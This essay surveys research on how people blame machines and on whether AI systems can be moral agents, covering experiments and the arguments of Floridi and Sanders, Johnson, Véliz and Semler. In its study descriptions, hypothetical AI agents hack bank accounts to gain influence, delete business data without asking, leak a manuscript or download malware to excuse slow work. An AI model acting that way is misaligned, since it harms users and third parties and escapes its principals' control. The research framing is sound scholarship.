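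Hidalgo and colleagues explain much of this by how people assign intention. People tend to see either a lot of intention in a human action or hardly any, and place machines somewhere in between. They fully excuse a driver who skids, but not a self-driving car that does the same. They see more intention in a manager who underpays women than in an algorithm that does so. But by the book's own account, this explains most of the gap for unfair treatment and not the gap for physical harm. People may simply expect more of machines. In *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2024) review evidence that drivers want a self-driving car to be much safer than they are themselves, while greatly overrating their own driving.

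Their review confirms that several research groups have found the contrast between car crashes and discrimination, but finds it unclear whether people are also harsher on machines for other kinds of accident. It also reports that when a car and its human driver both fail to avoid a pedestrian, people usually blame the human more.

Another of Hidalgo's stories fits the slogan less well. A tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000 people, and a politician or an algorithm can either save half of them for certain or take a 50% chance of saving everyone. When the gamble failed, participants thought much better of the politician than of the algorithm, even though they saw the two decisions as about equally intentional. They also thought better of the politician when the gamble succeeded. If people judged machines purely by outcomes, they should have rated the algorithm as highly as the politician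 for saving the whole town.

These experiments don't show whether people ought to be harsher on the car, and asking more participants wouldn't settle the question. Hidalgo and colleagues call their book "strictly positive", meaning that it describes how people judge without recommending anything. They worry that people may reject a diagnostic tool that is more accurate than doctors because its mistakes upset them more. But a fault in one car's software is probably in thousands of other cars, which seems a decent reason to take its crash more seriously than one driver's skid.

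### A formula for wrongness

To look for a general pattern, Hidalgo and colleagues took more than 27,000 individual responses and fitted the same formula separately to the judgements of humans and of machines:

W = b₁H + b₂I + b₃(H × I)

W is perceived wrongness, H is perceived harm and I is perceived intention, all on scales from 0 to 1. The full model also has terms for constant differences between participants, since some people are stricter than others. Without those terms, the fitted weights were:

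| | Harm (b₁) | Intention (b₂) | Harm × intention (b₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 0.345 | −0.168 | 0.303 |
| Humans | 0.182 | −0.163 | 0.513 |

Harm on its own (b₁) has nearly twice as much weight for machines, while the product of harm and intention (b₃) has much more weight for humans. If the perceived harm of an action rises from 0.2 to 0.8, its wrongness rises by 0.6 × (b₁ + b₃I), where I is intention. For something close to an accident, with an intention of 0.1, the increase is 0.23 for a machine and 0.14 for a human. For something deliberate, with an intention of 0.9, it is 0.37 for a machine and 0.39 for a human. So greater harm adds considerably more to the wrongness of an accident if a machine caused it, but adds about the same amount to the wrongness of a deliberate action whether a machine or a human did it.

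The slogan exaggerates this result for both humans and machines. Harm alone explained more than 40% of the variation in wrongness for both, while intention alone explained at most 2%, even for humans. Intention explained so little partly because some of the stories are about good deeds, which seem less wrong the more intentional they are. People judge humans by outcomes too, and intention affects how much the outcome counts against them. Intention has a similar but weaker effect when people judge machines. The product of harm and intention had a weight of 0.303 for machines, so intent isn't "irrelevant" to those judgments, as Hidalgo claims it is in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*.

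The formula also can't show how people arrive at their verdicts. It treats harm and intention as inputs and wrongness as the output, but all three ratings change depending on whether the actor is a human or a machine. Someone who already thinks the car did something terrible might therefore rate the injury as more harmful. Hidalgo and colleagues acknowledge that treating harm and intention as inputs is a "heroic assumption", a term in statistics for an assumption that people use without believing it.

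### Robots at the switch

The idea that people want machines to produce the best result predates the book. In 2015 Bertram Malle and colleagues published two online experiments, with 316 participants in total, on a version of the trolley problem set in a coal mine. A repairman or an advanced repair robot sees a runaway train carrying four miners towards a wall. Switching the train to a side track would save the four but kill one miner working there. Participants blamed the human more for switching the train and the robot more for not switching it.

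The effect may depend on details. Hidalgo and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same questions and 200 people, and found only a slight difference in the same direction, which was not statistically significant. But *Which robot am I thinking about?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2016) found further evidence of the asymmetry, and noted that people seem to imagine a mechanical-looking robot when they read such stories. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) reports that both American and Japanese participants put more blame on robots that fail to intervene.

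This fits the slogan fairly well, since four deaths are a worse outcome than one. But participants who blamed a robot for doing nothing also assumed it should have acted, so they were holding it to a standard as well as judging it by the number of deaths.

### Machines that seem to plan or feel

If people judge machines differently from humans because they think machines lack minds, describing a machine as more like a person should make the difference smaller. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, tested this with 625 people in the UK, who all read about Alice. Among other things, Alice accidentally digs up a grave, plagiarises song lyrics and underpays female employees. One group read that she was human. The other four read that she was a machine, each with a different combination of high or low "agency" (the ability to plan and act) and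 high or low "experience" (the ability to feel).

Agency made a difference, and experience made none that held up across the researchers' statistical models. After dropping the terms that weren't robust, Zhang and colleagues arrived at these formulas:

H: W = 0.161 + 0.204H + 0.372I + 0.226HI

High-agency machine: W = 0.198 + 0.215H + 0.222I + 0.310HI

Low-agency machine: W = 0.198 + 0.380H + 0.222I

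Putting in values for a severe accident and for a deliberate act that does the same harm gives the following predictions.

| | Severe accident (H = 0.8, I = 0.1) | Deliberate harm (H = 0.8, I = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| High-agency machine | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Low-agency machine | 0.52 | 0.70 |

People judge a machine more like a human when it can plan, excusing its accidents more and condemning its deliberate harm more. They judge even a low-agency machine's action as worse if it looks intentional. Averaged over all combinations of harm and intention, the gap between judgements of humans and of machines is 0.068 for low-agency machines and 0.030 for high-agency ones.

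These differences are small on a scale from 0 to 1, and adding agency and experience to the model raised the share of variation it explained only from 27.0% to 27.6%. The researchers' concept of agency is also close to what philosophers would call moral agency. To check that their descriptions had worked, they asked participants how well Alice could restrain herself, remember things and tell right from wrong. A participant who thinks a machine can tell right from wrong has a good reason to judge it more like a person, and Semler would probably agree.

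### One bad assistant

People also generalize from one machine to others. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, first posted in 2024, describe two experiments about an office assistant who deliberately downloads malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind with work. In a neutral version, the assistant downloads ordinary software by the usual procedure. Participants then rated the assistant and a wider group on two scales from 1 to 7. "Negative moral agency" measured how likely the assistant or group was to do things like break the law against orders, and "positive moral agency" measured how likely they were to do things like risk injury to save someone.

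The 720 participants in the first experiment judged either chatbot assistants or human personal assistants as a group. The average rating of negative moral agency for chatbots in general was 2.74 after the neutral story and 3.93 after the story about misconduct. The rating for human assistants also rose after a colleague's misconduct, from 2.67 to 3.49, and the difference between the two effects wasn't statistically significant.

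In the second experiment, with 684 participants, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and the wider groups were all AIs and all humans. The AI's misconduct raised the score for AIs in general from 2.51 to 3.61, while a human's misconduct barely changed the score for humans in general, from 4.05 to 4.15. The AI's misconduct also made people less likely to agree that AIs deserve moral concern. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, but it is one in how fast opinions change, since even after the story of misconduct participants expected less wrongdoing from AIs than from humans.

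Suspecting one AI because of what another did is not obviously unfair when both are copies of the same model, since copies share their dispositions in a way that two secretaries don't. This is a poor reason to suspect a different company's model. The researchers also excluded about 18% of recruits, many for failing to identify whether the assistant was an AI or a human, so those who remained may have been unusually attentive.

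Despite its name, the scale measures how people think an AI is disposed to behave, not whether they regard it as a moral agent in the standard sense. Somebody could give a chatbot the top score for negative moral agency and still think that it has no grasp of right and wrong.

### Chatbots and AI agents

Most of these studies asked people to imagine machines they had never used. Recent experiments use more familiar systems. Almost half of American adults had used a generative AI chatbot by June 2026 (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*).

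*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports an experiment about an AI agent that raises money for its user by hacking into bank accounts. The theft is the same in every version of the scenario, but who decided on it varies. About 160 people rated how much blame each party deserved, from 0 to 100.

| Who decided | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
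|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the method | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI chose the method | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| The AI chose both | 73.2 | 49.4 |

Participants blamed the AI much more when the hacking was its own idea, which they would not have done if they judged machines only by outcomes. In an earlier experiment with 50 people, which used only the middle version, 26% of the written explanations mentioned intent or foresight. The AI's motive seems to have made no difference. Participants blamed it no more when it wanted the money to gain influence over society, as in the last version, than when it followed a request too eagerly, although the first motive is much more sinister.

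Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking. Participants then saw the human as the greater cause, even when the human did exactly what the AI had done before. Adding the AI's developer to the story reduced how much of the outcome participants attributed to the user, but not how much they attributed to the AI.

Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found less of a difference between humans and machines. Their participants put more blame on whoever had broken a norm, whether that was a person or an autonomous machine. These experiments didn't test the contrast between car accidents and discrimination, so it could still hold for today's systems. But they do count against the idea that people judge machines only by the results of their actions.

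Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had accidentally caused harm. Each juror judged two of four cases and divided the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. Of the 190 jurors who passed the checks on both cases, 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one. Jurors faulted the AI most often when it leaked a manuscript or deleted a business's data, and least often when a chatbot's weight-loss plan went wrong.

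Some of these jurors treated the AI as an independent party. One wrote that it "deserves the most blame because it deleted important business data" without checking with anyone. Another gave it some of the blame for repeating confidential information, but a smaller share because it was the company's job to teach it not to. Both jurors held the AI to a standard of care, and the second seemed to judge it as one might judge a badly trained guard dog.

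The researchers then told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the blame again. In 73% of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, at least part of its share went to the victim or the user instead of the company. Some of this was only arithmetic, because the remaining shares had to grow to add up to 100%. Even after allowing for that, 27% of the verdicts moved extra blame onto the victim or the user. One juror, who had given the AI 15%, raised the victim's share from 10% to 25% and the user's from 35% to 45%, and lowered the company's from 40% to 30%.

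### Whether blame implies a mind

According to the opposing argument, anyone who says a machine acted wrongly is assuming that moral reasons can guide it. In experiments, researchers can at least test whether people who condemn machines also say that machines have the relevant capacities.

Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* describes a study in which a driver used either an AI assistant or a navigation instrument without AI. Participants held the AI assistant partly responsible for what happened, even though they insisted it was merely a tool. They didn't hold the ordinary instrument responsible. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, a 2026 paper, reports that people who discuss an AI's wrongdoing use words such as "behave" and "intend" but shift the blame to the humans who designed it.

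Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* provides some evidence that people blame an AI more when they think it has human-like mental qualities. Among Nguyen's jurors, however, the fault they gave the AI had almost no relation to how much agency or feeling they saw in AI systems, with correlations of 0.12 and 0.11. This is a weak test because the questions were about the AI systems the jurors used in daily life, not the ones in the cases. In the same study, 66% of participants gave AI the lowest possible score for both pain and pleasure, and a third of participants blamed the AI.

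*Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* suggests that a lack of perceived agency might strengthen condemnation. Participants saw less moral agency in an AI driver than in a human one. The paper's explanation is that people think an AI can do only what it is programmed to do. The link to condemnation is speculative, but it would help explain why people excuse a human driver's accident but not a self-driving car's.

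A defender of the opposing argument could reply that people don't always notice what their words presuppose, so someone who calls an AI a mere tool and then blames it may be contradicting themselves. The experiments can't rule this out, partly because of how the question was asked. Zhang's participants had to rate each of Alice's actions on a five-point scale of moral wrongness, and none of the five points meant "this machine malfunctioned, and morality doesn't come into it". A participant who thought so might have chosen a high number because the machine had failed badly, or a low one because it had done nothing immoral. Researchers could distinguish moral judgments from judgments of malfunction by asking people to choose between "it did something morally wrong" and "it failed to do what it should". If most people still chose the first for a machine they regarded as a tool, Semler could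 say that they were speaking loosely, but it would be harder to claim that ordinary speech supports Semler's argument.

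## Moral agents without minds: the proposal of Floridi and Sanders

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) argue that a moral agent does not need a mind, a position they call "mind-less morality". On their view, a spam filter can be a good or evil moral agent, although it would be ridiculous to blame it. Someone who accepts this position can call a machine's conduct wrong while still holding that only moral agents can do wrong.

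Floridi and Sanders ask the reader to imagine watching two carers, H and W, through a hospital's security camera. Both record a patient's condition, adjust the room temperature without being told to, and change their routines when a treatment fails. Then H kills the patient, whereas W would have cured her. One is human and the other is artificial, but the footage doesn't show which. They think that anyone who would call the human a moral agent on this evidence should say the same of the machine. Much of their argument is an attempt to answer the obvious objection that the footage leaves out what makes the human a moral agent.

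### Choosing what to observe

The method begins with a level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer takes into account. Suppose three people are discussing an object. A collector says that it has had only one owner, a hobby mechanic says that the engine isn't the original, and an economist says that spare parts are expensive. They are probably talking about a car, and each describes it correctly at a different level. Floridi and Sanders think the question "Is this thing an agent?" has no answer until somebody chooses a level.

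At the chosen level, the observer applies three tests:

- **Interactivity:** the thing and its environment can act on each other.
- **Autonomy:** it can change its state without directly responding to something outside it.
- **Adaptability:** its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

Anything that meets all three criteria is an agent at that level of abstraction, and it is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. Having effects is not enough to make something an agent, so an earthquake does not qualify.

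Their main illustration is Menace, a device that Donald Michie built from matchboxes and beads to play noughts and crosses. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position it can face, and each coloured bead in a box stands for a possible move. The operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position and plays that move. If Menace loses, the operator removes a bead for each move it made. If it wins or ties, the operator adds beads instead, so that after enough games Menace never loses.

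| What the observer records | Interactive? | Autonomous? | Adaptive? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One game | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A long series of games | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The games, the beads and the operating rules | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Menace stops being an agent in the last row because somebody who can see the beads knows that its rules never change. The operator always draws from the matching box and then adds or removes beads, and only the number of beads changes between games.

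Floridi and Sanders apply this to software. Most users can't read a program's code, so the appropriate level of abstraction for them hides it, and at that level a program that learns is an agent. Oddly, a company could then stop its program from being a moral agent, as far as its users are concerned, by publishing the code, even if the program kept treating everybody exactly as before.

Floridi and Sanders think some levels of abstraction are better than others, because they can be more informative and explain the evidence better. But by that standard, the best description of Menace seems to include the beads, and at that level Menace isn't an agent.

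### The moral threshold

Once something counts as an agent, the observer can judge it with a threshold function, *f*, which turns the values of the observed features into a number. People then choose a tolerance, *t*. The agent is morally good if

*f* ≤ *t* at all times

and morally evil if some action takes *f* above *t*. For a hospital thermostat that monitors patients, *f* could be the distance between their actual and their desired well-being. For a spam filter, it could be the percentage of messages that the filter sorts wrongly.

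Suppose the clinic has a spam filter that learns from its users. It handles 1,000 messages a week, 100 of them from patients, and the clinic sets the tolerance at 2%.

| Week | Errors in all 1,000 messages | Errors in the 100 from patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 (1.2%) | 1 (1%) |
| 2 | 15 (1.5%) | 0 (0%) |
| 3 | 9 (0.9%) | 1 (1%) |
| 4 | 14 (1.4%) | 7 (7%) |

The filter's moral status depends on the level at which it is described, even though its behavior is the same. At a level that records only the totals, *f* is the overall error rate. It never rises above 1.5%, so the filter is good. At a level that also records who sent each message, *f* can be the highest error rate for any group of senders. That rate reaches 7% in week 4, so the filter is evil. At a level that includes the filter's code and stored data, the filter is not adaptive, so it isn't an agent and is neither good nor evil.

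The verdict depends on what people record, but this is true of any assessment, so it isn't a serious objection. A clinic that counts only totals will not notice that patients' messages are disappearing. The second verdict is better than the first because those messages matter more than advertisements for printer ink, but this reason comes from outside the method. The tolerance, which Floridi and Sanders say people must set by ethical judgement, also comes from outside it.

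The method can't distinguish moral standards from other kinds either. In an example they admit is contrived, Floridi and Sanders suggest that Menace could supply the opponent in a commercial computer game. It would then behave "unethically" if it still lost after a sufficient learning period, because players would win too easily and the game might not sell. Most people would call such a game a disappointing product without thinking that Menace had done anything unethical.

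A threshold therefore works like the clinic's rules about urgent patients, and calling a system "evil" means only that it violated a threshold. Semler could accept all these verdicts about the filter and still deny that the filter did anything wrong.

### Purpose, intention, freedom and responsibility

Floridi and Sanders consider four reasons for thinking that their account leaves out something essential.

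One objection is that artificial agents have no goals. Floridi and Sanders reply that an observer can add goal-directed behaviour to the list of features. H, the human, and W, the machine, would both show it, so it can't distinguish them.

Another objection is that a moral agent must mean to do what it does and be aware of doing it. Floridi and Sanders answer that this would require privileged access to the agent's mental states, which nobody can guarantee. They think intentions matter only later, when people ask whether the agent was responsible. But observers can test for functional intentions by looking at behaviour, without privileged access, so Floridi and Sanders could have included such intentions from the start. This would still not satisfy an opponent who means conscious intentions.

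Their answer about freedom is weaker. Floridi and Sanders say that artificial agents are already free in the sense of being non-deterministic, and that these agents could have acted differently had they chosen differently. But a roulette wheel may also be non-deterministic, at least at a level of abstraction that leaves out the physics. Floridi and Sanders also assume that artificial agents choose, which is what the opponent doubts.

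Floridi and Sanders think only the objection from responsibility is strong. They concede that nobody should scold a phone app, but deny that moral evaluation is limited to beings that can be responsible. Parents, for example, morally evaluate the behaviour of children who are too young to be responsible. Their other examples are rescue dogs, which save lives although for the dogs it is a game, and Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother despite trying to avoid both.

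These examples support the conceptual claim that something can be morally evaluated without being responsible, but they are poor evidence that something can be a moral agent without being responsible. On Semler's account, the dog isn't a moral agent, and a very young child may not be one either. Oedipus is an ordinary adult with an excuse, so we learn little from his case about beings that could never be responsible.

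### Accountability and censure

Floridi and Sanders call an agent morally accountable for something morally good or bad if the agent is its source. To be morally responsible, the agent must also have had the right intentional states. Their use of "accountable" is confusing because Watson uses "accountability" for something much more demanding. When Floridi and Sanders say that a program is accountable for a harm, they mean little more than that the program caused it.

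Floridi and Sanders want the weaker notion of moral agency because it can be hard to find a responsible human. Teams write software using components of uncertain origin, managers influence the design, other people test it, and the program may then learn from its users. Floridi and Sanders worry that people who insist on finding a culprit will assign responsibility "at any cost". With their notion, people can identify the program as the source of the harm and do something about it.

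Floridi and Sanders model their proposed measures on how societies treat human wrongdoers. Mild social censure corresponds to monitoring and modifying the program, isolation to disconnecting it from other systems, and capital punishment to deleting it without a backup. They point out that antivirus software already offers a similar range of options, such as warning, repair, quarantine and deletion. They don't regard these measures as punishing the program, any more than building higher banks punishes a river that floods.

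The river is a better comparison than capital punishment. As *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* explains, penalties influence officials because people can suffer, value their time and want to keep their jobs. Deleting the clinic's scheduling agent would protect patients, but it wouldn't give the next agent a reason to behave better. It might also satisfy the public enough that nobody asked who had bought the agent. The same paper calls arrangements in which responsibility dissipates like this "ethics sinks", and blames them on how people design the technology and the institution.

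### Artificial evil

The idea of a harm with a source but no culprit comes from an earlier paper by Floridi and Sanders, *Artificial Evil and the Foundation of Computer Ethics*. They start from the traditional division between moral evil, such as torture, and natural evil, such as an earthquake. They think some harms fit neither category. For instance, a computerised monitor might restart during an operation because its software isn't fully compatible with another program, putting the patient at greater risk. They call this artificial evil and classify its sources as follows.

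| | Natural | Artificial |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | A person, an animal | A robot, a software virus |
| Not autonomous | A flood, an earthquake | Traffic, pollution |

Moral evil comes from an autonomous natural agent that is responsible for what it does. Other natural agents produce natural evil, and artificial agents, whether autonomous or not, produce artificial evil.

The main objection is that artificial evil is just human evil carried out by other means. Floridi and Sanders accept this for pollution, which depends directly on what people do. They reject it for autonomous programs, which they compare to children. Parents may deserve part of the blame for what a child does, but people don't normally blame them for the misdeeds of a grown child. They add that someone who gives you a coin is hardly responsible for the decisions you make by tossing it.

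Neither comparison fits the clinic very well. A company can test an AI system in advance, sell copies to hospitals and keep the ability to recall them all, while parents can't do this with a child. And if a company sold hospitals a coin-tossing machine for deciding who gets a ventilator, we would hold the company responsible.

Another part of the paper counts against Floridi and Sanders's conclusion. They observe that technology keeps turning natural evil into moral evil, because people become responsible for harms they learn to prevent. They say that a future death from smallpox would be a moral evil. The same should apply to artificial evil. If a week of testing would have revealed that the scheduling agent ignores urgency, the missed care is a human failure, however autonomous the agent was.

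This paper also contains an early version of the threshold. People rank the possible states of a computer system from better to worse, and an action is evil if it can move the system to a worse state. The ranking again requires a value judgement, since deleting files could destroy somebody's work or clear out rubbish. But the agent itself counts as evil only if it is a regular source of evil actions, whereas under the later threshold a single violation is enough.

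### Objections to the level and the threshold

*Levels of Abstraction and Morality* (2012) criticises the threshold functions, the three tests and the examples. It concludes that no level of abstraction is natural, and that the one Floridi and Sanders use for moral agents is "too artificial and too simple" to characterise morality. Floridi and Sanders could reply that a level only has to suit its purpose. The complaint about simplicity is harder to answer, because interactivity, autonomy and adaptability are not specific to morality. The moral content comes entirely from the phrase "moral good or evil", which the tests leave unexplained, and from the people who set the tolerance.

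Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, accept the idea of levels but look at the same program from the designer's level as well as the user's. They imagine that a table controls the program. If the program can't modify the table, we can see at the designer's level that it differs from a human being. They conclude that it isn't a moral agent and that the designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. Even if the program can modify the whole table, and meets the conditions that Floridi and Sanders set, they think the designer retains "strong moral responsibility". This seems right, since somebody decided to release a program that could rewrite its own rules.

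Floridi and Sanders may not need to disagree, because a program can be accountable in their sense while its designer is responsible. The conflict is with their earlier paper, where they say that autonomous programs may act in ways for which their creators are not morally accountable. Today's language models also complicate the contrast between users and designers, because a developer can have access to every number inside a model and still be unable to say what rule it is following.

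Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, objects that Floridi and Sanders lower the threshold for moral agency and so give up the intuition that humans have a special relation to morality. Coeckelbergh also doubts their claim that the approach avoids a human point of view, because people decide what counts as a "system". But a concept invented by humans can still apply equally to humans and machines, as "weighs 80 kilograms" does.

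Coeckelbergh's alternative is based on appearances. In everyday life we hold people responsible because of how they seem to us, without first proving that they have minds or free will. If a robot appeared to have the same capacities, we would be justified in treating it as a "virtual" moral agent with "virtual" responsibility. Until then, we should blame its users and designers. In 2009 Coeckelbergh thought it "unlikely that such a virtually free, imaginative robot will ever be built". Chatbots can now discuss their reasons and apologise for their mistakes, so some of them may already be close to this standard. The proposal has a serious weakness, because it lets a company shift some responsibility onto its product by making the product sound sorry.

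### A dispute about facts or about a word?

Brey also rejects the proposal, and prefers to call machines "moral factors". But he agrees with Floridi and Sanders on most of the facts. All three think that artificial agents can cause harm, that some of them act with a degree of independence, and that it makes no sense to blame them. Brey judges concepts by their usefulness, and he objects to removing responsibility from the concept of moral agency because people have traditionally associated the two so strongly. He suggests the term "quasi-moral agent" for a machine that can reason about moral questions but can't be responsible.

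Some writers treat agency as a matter of fact. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes an approach that bases agency on biology. This approach requires an agent, among other things, to maintain its own boundaries and have norms that come from what it needs to survive. Barandiaran and Almendros (2025) applied these conditions and concluded that current large language models are not agents of any kind. They disagree with Floridi and Sanders about more than vocabulary, because they think agency is a matter of fact.

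Floridi and Sanders also disagree with Brey on a moral question. In their paper on artificial evil, they hold that a machine can do harm for which no human is to blame, while Brey assigns responsibility for what artefacts do only to humans. No choice of words will settle this disagreement, because someone could adopt Brey's vocabulary and still believe that some harms are no human's fault.

The rest of the dispute is about which word does less harm. Calling the clinic's software a moral agent emphasizes that it learns and acts without step-by-step approval, and lets people use the same word for software, companies and governments. But most people who hear a program called a "morally accountable agent" will think it is being blamed, and the clinic's managers may be happy to let it take the blame. *Asymmetric Communication* maintains that accountability "cannot migrate to machines". This is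 compatible with Floridi and Sanders's claim that the machine was merely the source of the harm, although the two positions sound contradictory.

Brey's vocabulary makes that misunderstanding less likely, but it puts the scheduling agent in the same category as a speed bump. Anyone discussing what is new about the agent then needs further terms, such as "quasi-moral", and has to explain those too. Fourie suggests separating moral agency from legal agency, which a company can have without anybody supposing it has a conscience. This lets lawyers discuss the legal status of AI systems without first deciding whether they are moral agents.

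Brey's choice seems better for everyday criticism of machines. The useful part of the method is stating what one measured and how much failure one will tolerate, and the clinic can do this for its spam filter without calling the filter good or evil.

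## What moral agency requires and whether AI systems have it

Floridi and Sanders thought that a spam filter can be a moral agent. If they were right, some AI systems are already moral agents. Philosophers who deny that machines are moral agents require more, such as mental states, freedom, feelings or commitments. Some of their arguments would rule out any computer, however sophisticated, while others depend on how well the systems available at the time performed.

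### Intentions and freedom

Deborah Johnson set out a traditional account of moral agency in 2006. As Behdadi and Munthe summarise it, a moral agent:

- causes a physical event with its body;
- has an internal state made up of its own desires, beliefs and similar states, which together give it a reason to act;
- causes the event directly through that internal state;
- produces some effect of moral importance.

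The clinic's scheduling agent does fairly well on this list. It changes an appointment, the change comes from something inside the program, and a patient may go without care. Johnson thinks computers fail only because their internal states aren't mental. Her argument is roughly this:

1. A moral agent acts from its own mental states, including an intention that it forms freely.
2. Computers have no mental states, and no intentions that arise from freedom.
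3. So computers are not moral agents.

Johnson still calls computers moral entities, unlike rocks, because people make them on purpose and act through them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) explains, she worries that treating a computer as an independent moral agent would draw attention away from the people who build and use it.

The appeal to freedom is the weakest part of the argument. Johnson thinks accountability makes sense only because human behaviour is partly non-deterministic, but admits that this non-determinism is "somewhat mysterious". It is hard to show that machines lack something nobody can describe in people. Behdadi and Munthe add that engineers might be able to build it into machines.

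Other critics say that a machine can't be autonomous because somebody engineered it. But parents supply a child's genes and much of its early instruction, and the child can still grow up to be a moral agent. A narrower objection is more convincing. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* points out that designers can make an AI system respond to incentives and can just as easily make it stop, or simply instruct it to change. In Himma's example, someone injects another person with a drug that causes helpless rage, so the victim doesn't freely choose what they do next. A user who talks a chatbot out of its principles with one clever message may be doing something similar. But the drug excuses only what the victim does under its influence. The victim was a moral agent before the injection and will be one again when the drug wears off.

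### Accountability without shame

Himma thinks a moral agent must be able to choose freely and to know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong involves having moral concepts, grasping basic principles, noticing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in obvious cases, such as setting fire to a person. Nothing on this list clearly excludes a computer. Himma brings in consciousness through accountability:

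1. Moral agents are accountable for what they do.
2. To hold someone accountable is to respond with praise, reward, censure or punishment.
3. Those responses are rational only towards beings that can experience states like pride and shame.
4. So moral agents must be conscious.

This would exclude only machines that aren't conscious, and Himma thinks a sufficiently sophisticated machine might be.

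The premise about pride and shame conflates two reasons for not blaming something, that blame would have no effect on it and that it doesn't deserve blame. Scolding a swindler who has never felt shame may have no effect, but most people would still say the swindler deserves it. Semler makes a similar point about praise. If we praise people partly to make them happy, there is no use in praising a machine that can't be happy, but what it did might still be praiseworthy.

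### Moral zombies

In philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves in the same way, but has no experiences. It cries at sad films without feeling sad. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks whether such a being could be a moral agent, and argues that it could not. She thinks algorithms are like zombies in the relevant respect, although they copy only some of what people do. Her main argument is:

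1. To act for a moral reason, a being must value something.
2. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can value anything.
3. Algorithms can't feel.
4. So algorithms can't act for moral reasons, and are not moral agents.

Véliz argues that a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping is following an instruction. The shopper's aching arms are not a reason for the robot to help, because it has no idea what aching arms feel like and no desire to relieve them. Its "values" are at most items on a list with numbers attached. People, by contrast, imagine what their actions would do to others and feel distress or pleasure at the thought.

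Véliz also argues that nobody can reduce morality to a set of instructions. A programmer might tell a robot never to make people cry, and then have to add an exception for vaccinating children, and then another. This is a good objection to robots that follow lists of rules, but systems that learn from examples can handle the vaccination case without anybody writing an exception. Véliz's remark that you can't persuade an algorithm, only program it, is also dated, because people now change what chatbots do by giving them reasons in ordinary sentences, although it is debatable whether the chatbots treat them as reasons.

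Like Johnson, Véliz worries that calling algorithms moral agents would let the people behind them escape responsibility. That may be a good reason to avoid the label, but it isn't evidence that algorithms aren't moral agents.

### Could a moral agent feel nothing?

Semler, whose doctoral thesis Véliz supervised, rejects her view that a moral agent must have experiences, but agrees that its information must be available to its memory and reasoning. The argument takes Semler's four conditions for moral agency in turn.

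The beliefs and desires behind intentional actions often come without any feeling. Kaitlyn takes her passport to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, but holding that belief doesn't feel like anything. Thea wants a marker to write on a whiteboard, and that desire needn't feel like anything either.

Moral concepts are harder, because some of them concern feelings. A being that had never felt pain could still know how pain affects what people do, that people in pain want it to stop, and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this is enough for the being to know its obligations. Similarly, people blind from birth can have the concept of red, even though they lack part of what sighted people know about it.

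In Semler's view, responding to moral reasons doesn't require feelings either. If Aleks's quickest way home would injure a bystander, he should see the bystander, treat the injury as a reason to go another way, and do so. Véliz says he must also "feel the pull" of the reason. Semler replies that people sometimes decide rightly even when their feelings pull them in the wrong direction.

Moral understanding includes the ability to explain why an action is wrong and to judge similar new cases correctly. Véliz accepts that we can understand pains we have never had, but thinks we need some experience of pain to start from. Semler answers that we understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus, even though we can't imagine what it is like to be one. But everyone who understands this has felt pain, so the example doesn't show that a being could understand it without ever having felt pain. Semler acknowledges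 the problem and calls the claim partly speculative, since no known being has moral understanding without consciousness.

Semler is more convincing about knowledge than about caring. A being that feels nothing could know every relevant fact about aching arms and still not care. Semler answers that it could desire that others be well off, where a desire is whatever works together with beliefs to produce action. Véliz would say that this isn't really wanting anything. Both can appeal to David Hume. Véliz calls her view Humean because Hume thought beliefs alone can't move us to act morally, while Semler relies on a modern "Humean" account that defines desire by what it does, not how it feels. So the dispute depends largely on what a desire is, which experiments on chatbots can't settle.

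### Do existing systems have minds?

Semler's doubts about existing systems don't depend on consciousness. Semler tests them against two theories of what mental states are.

On one version of Dennett's intentional stance, something has beliefs and desires if assuming that it does is useful for explaining its behaviour. Semler argues that language models fail this test because their apparent beliefs are too unstable. In a game of twenty questions, a chatbot may not pick an object at the start, as a person would, and may name a different one each time the user asks it to redo its final answer. Semler also cites experiments in which language models decoded a simple cipher better when the hidden message was a common phrase, and sorted words into alphabetical order better than into reverse order. These results are easy to explain if the models are predicting likely words. Chess programs fail the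 test for a different reason. If chess gained a new rule, AlphaZero would keep breaking it however often it lost, because it stopped learning when its training ended.

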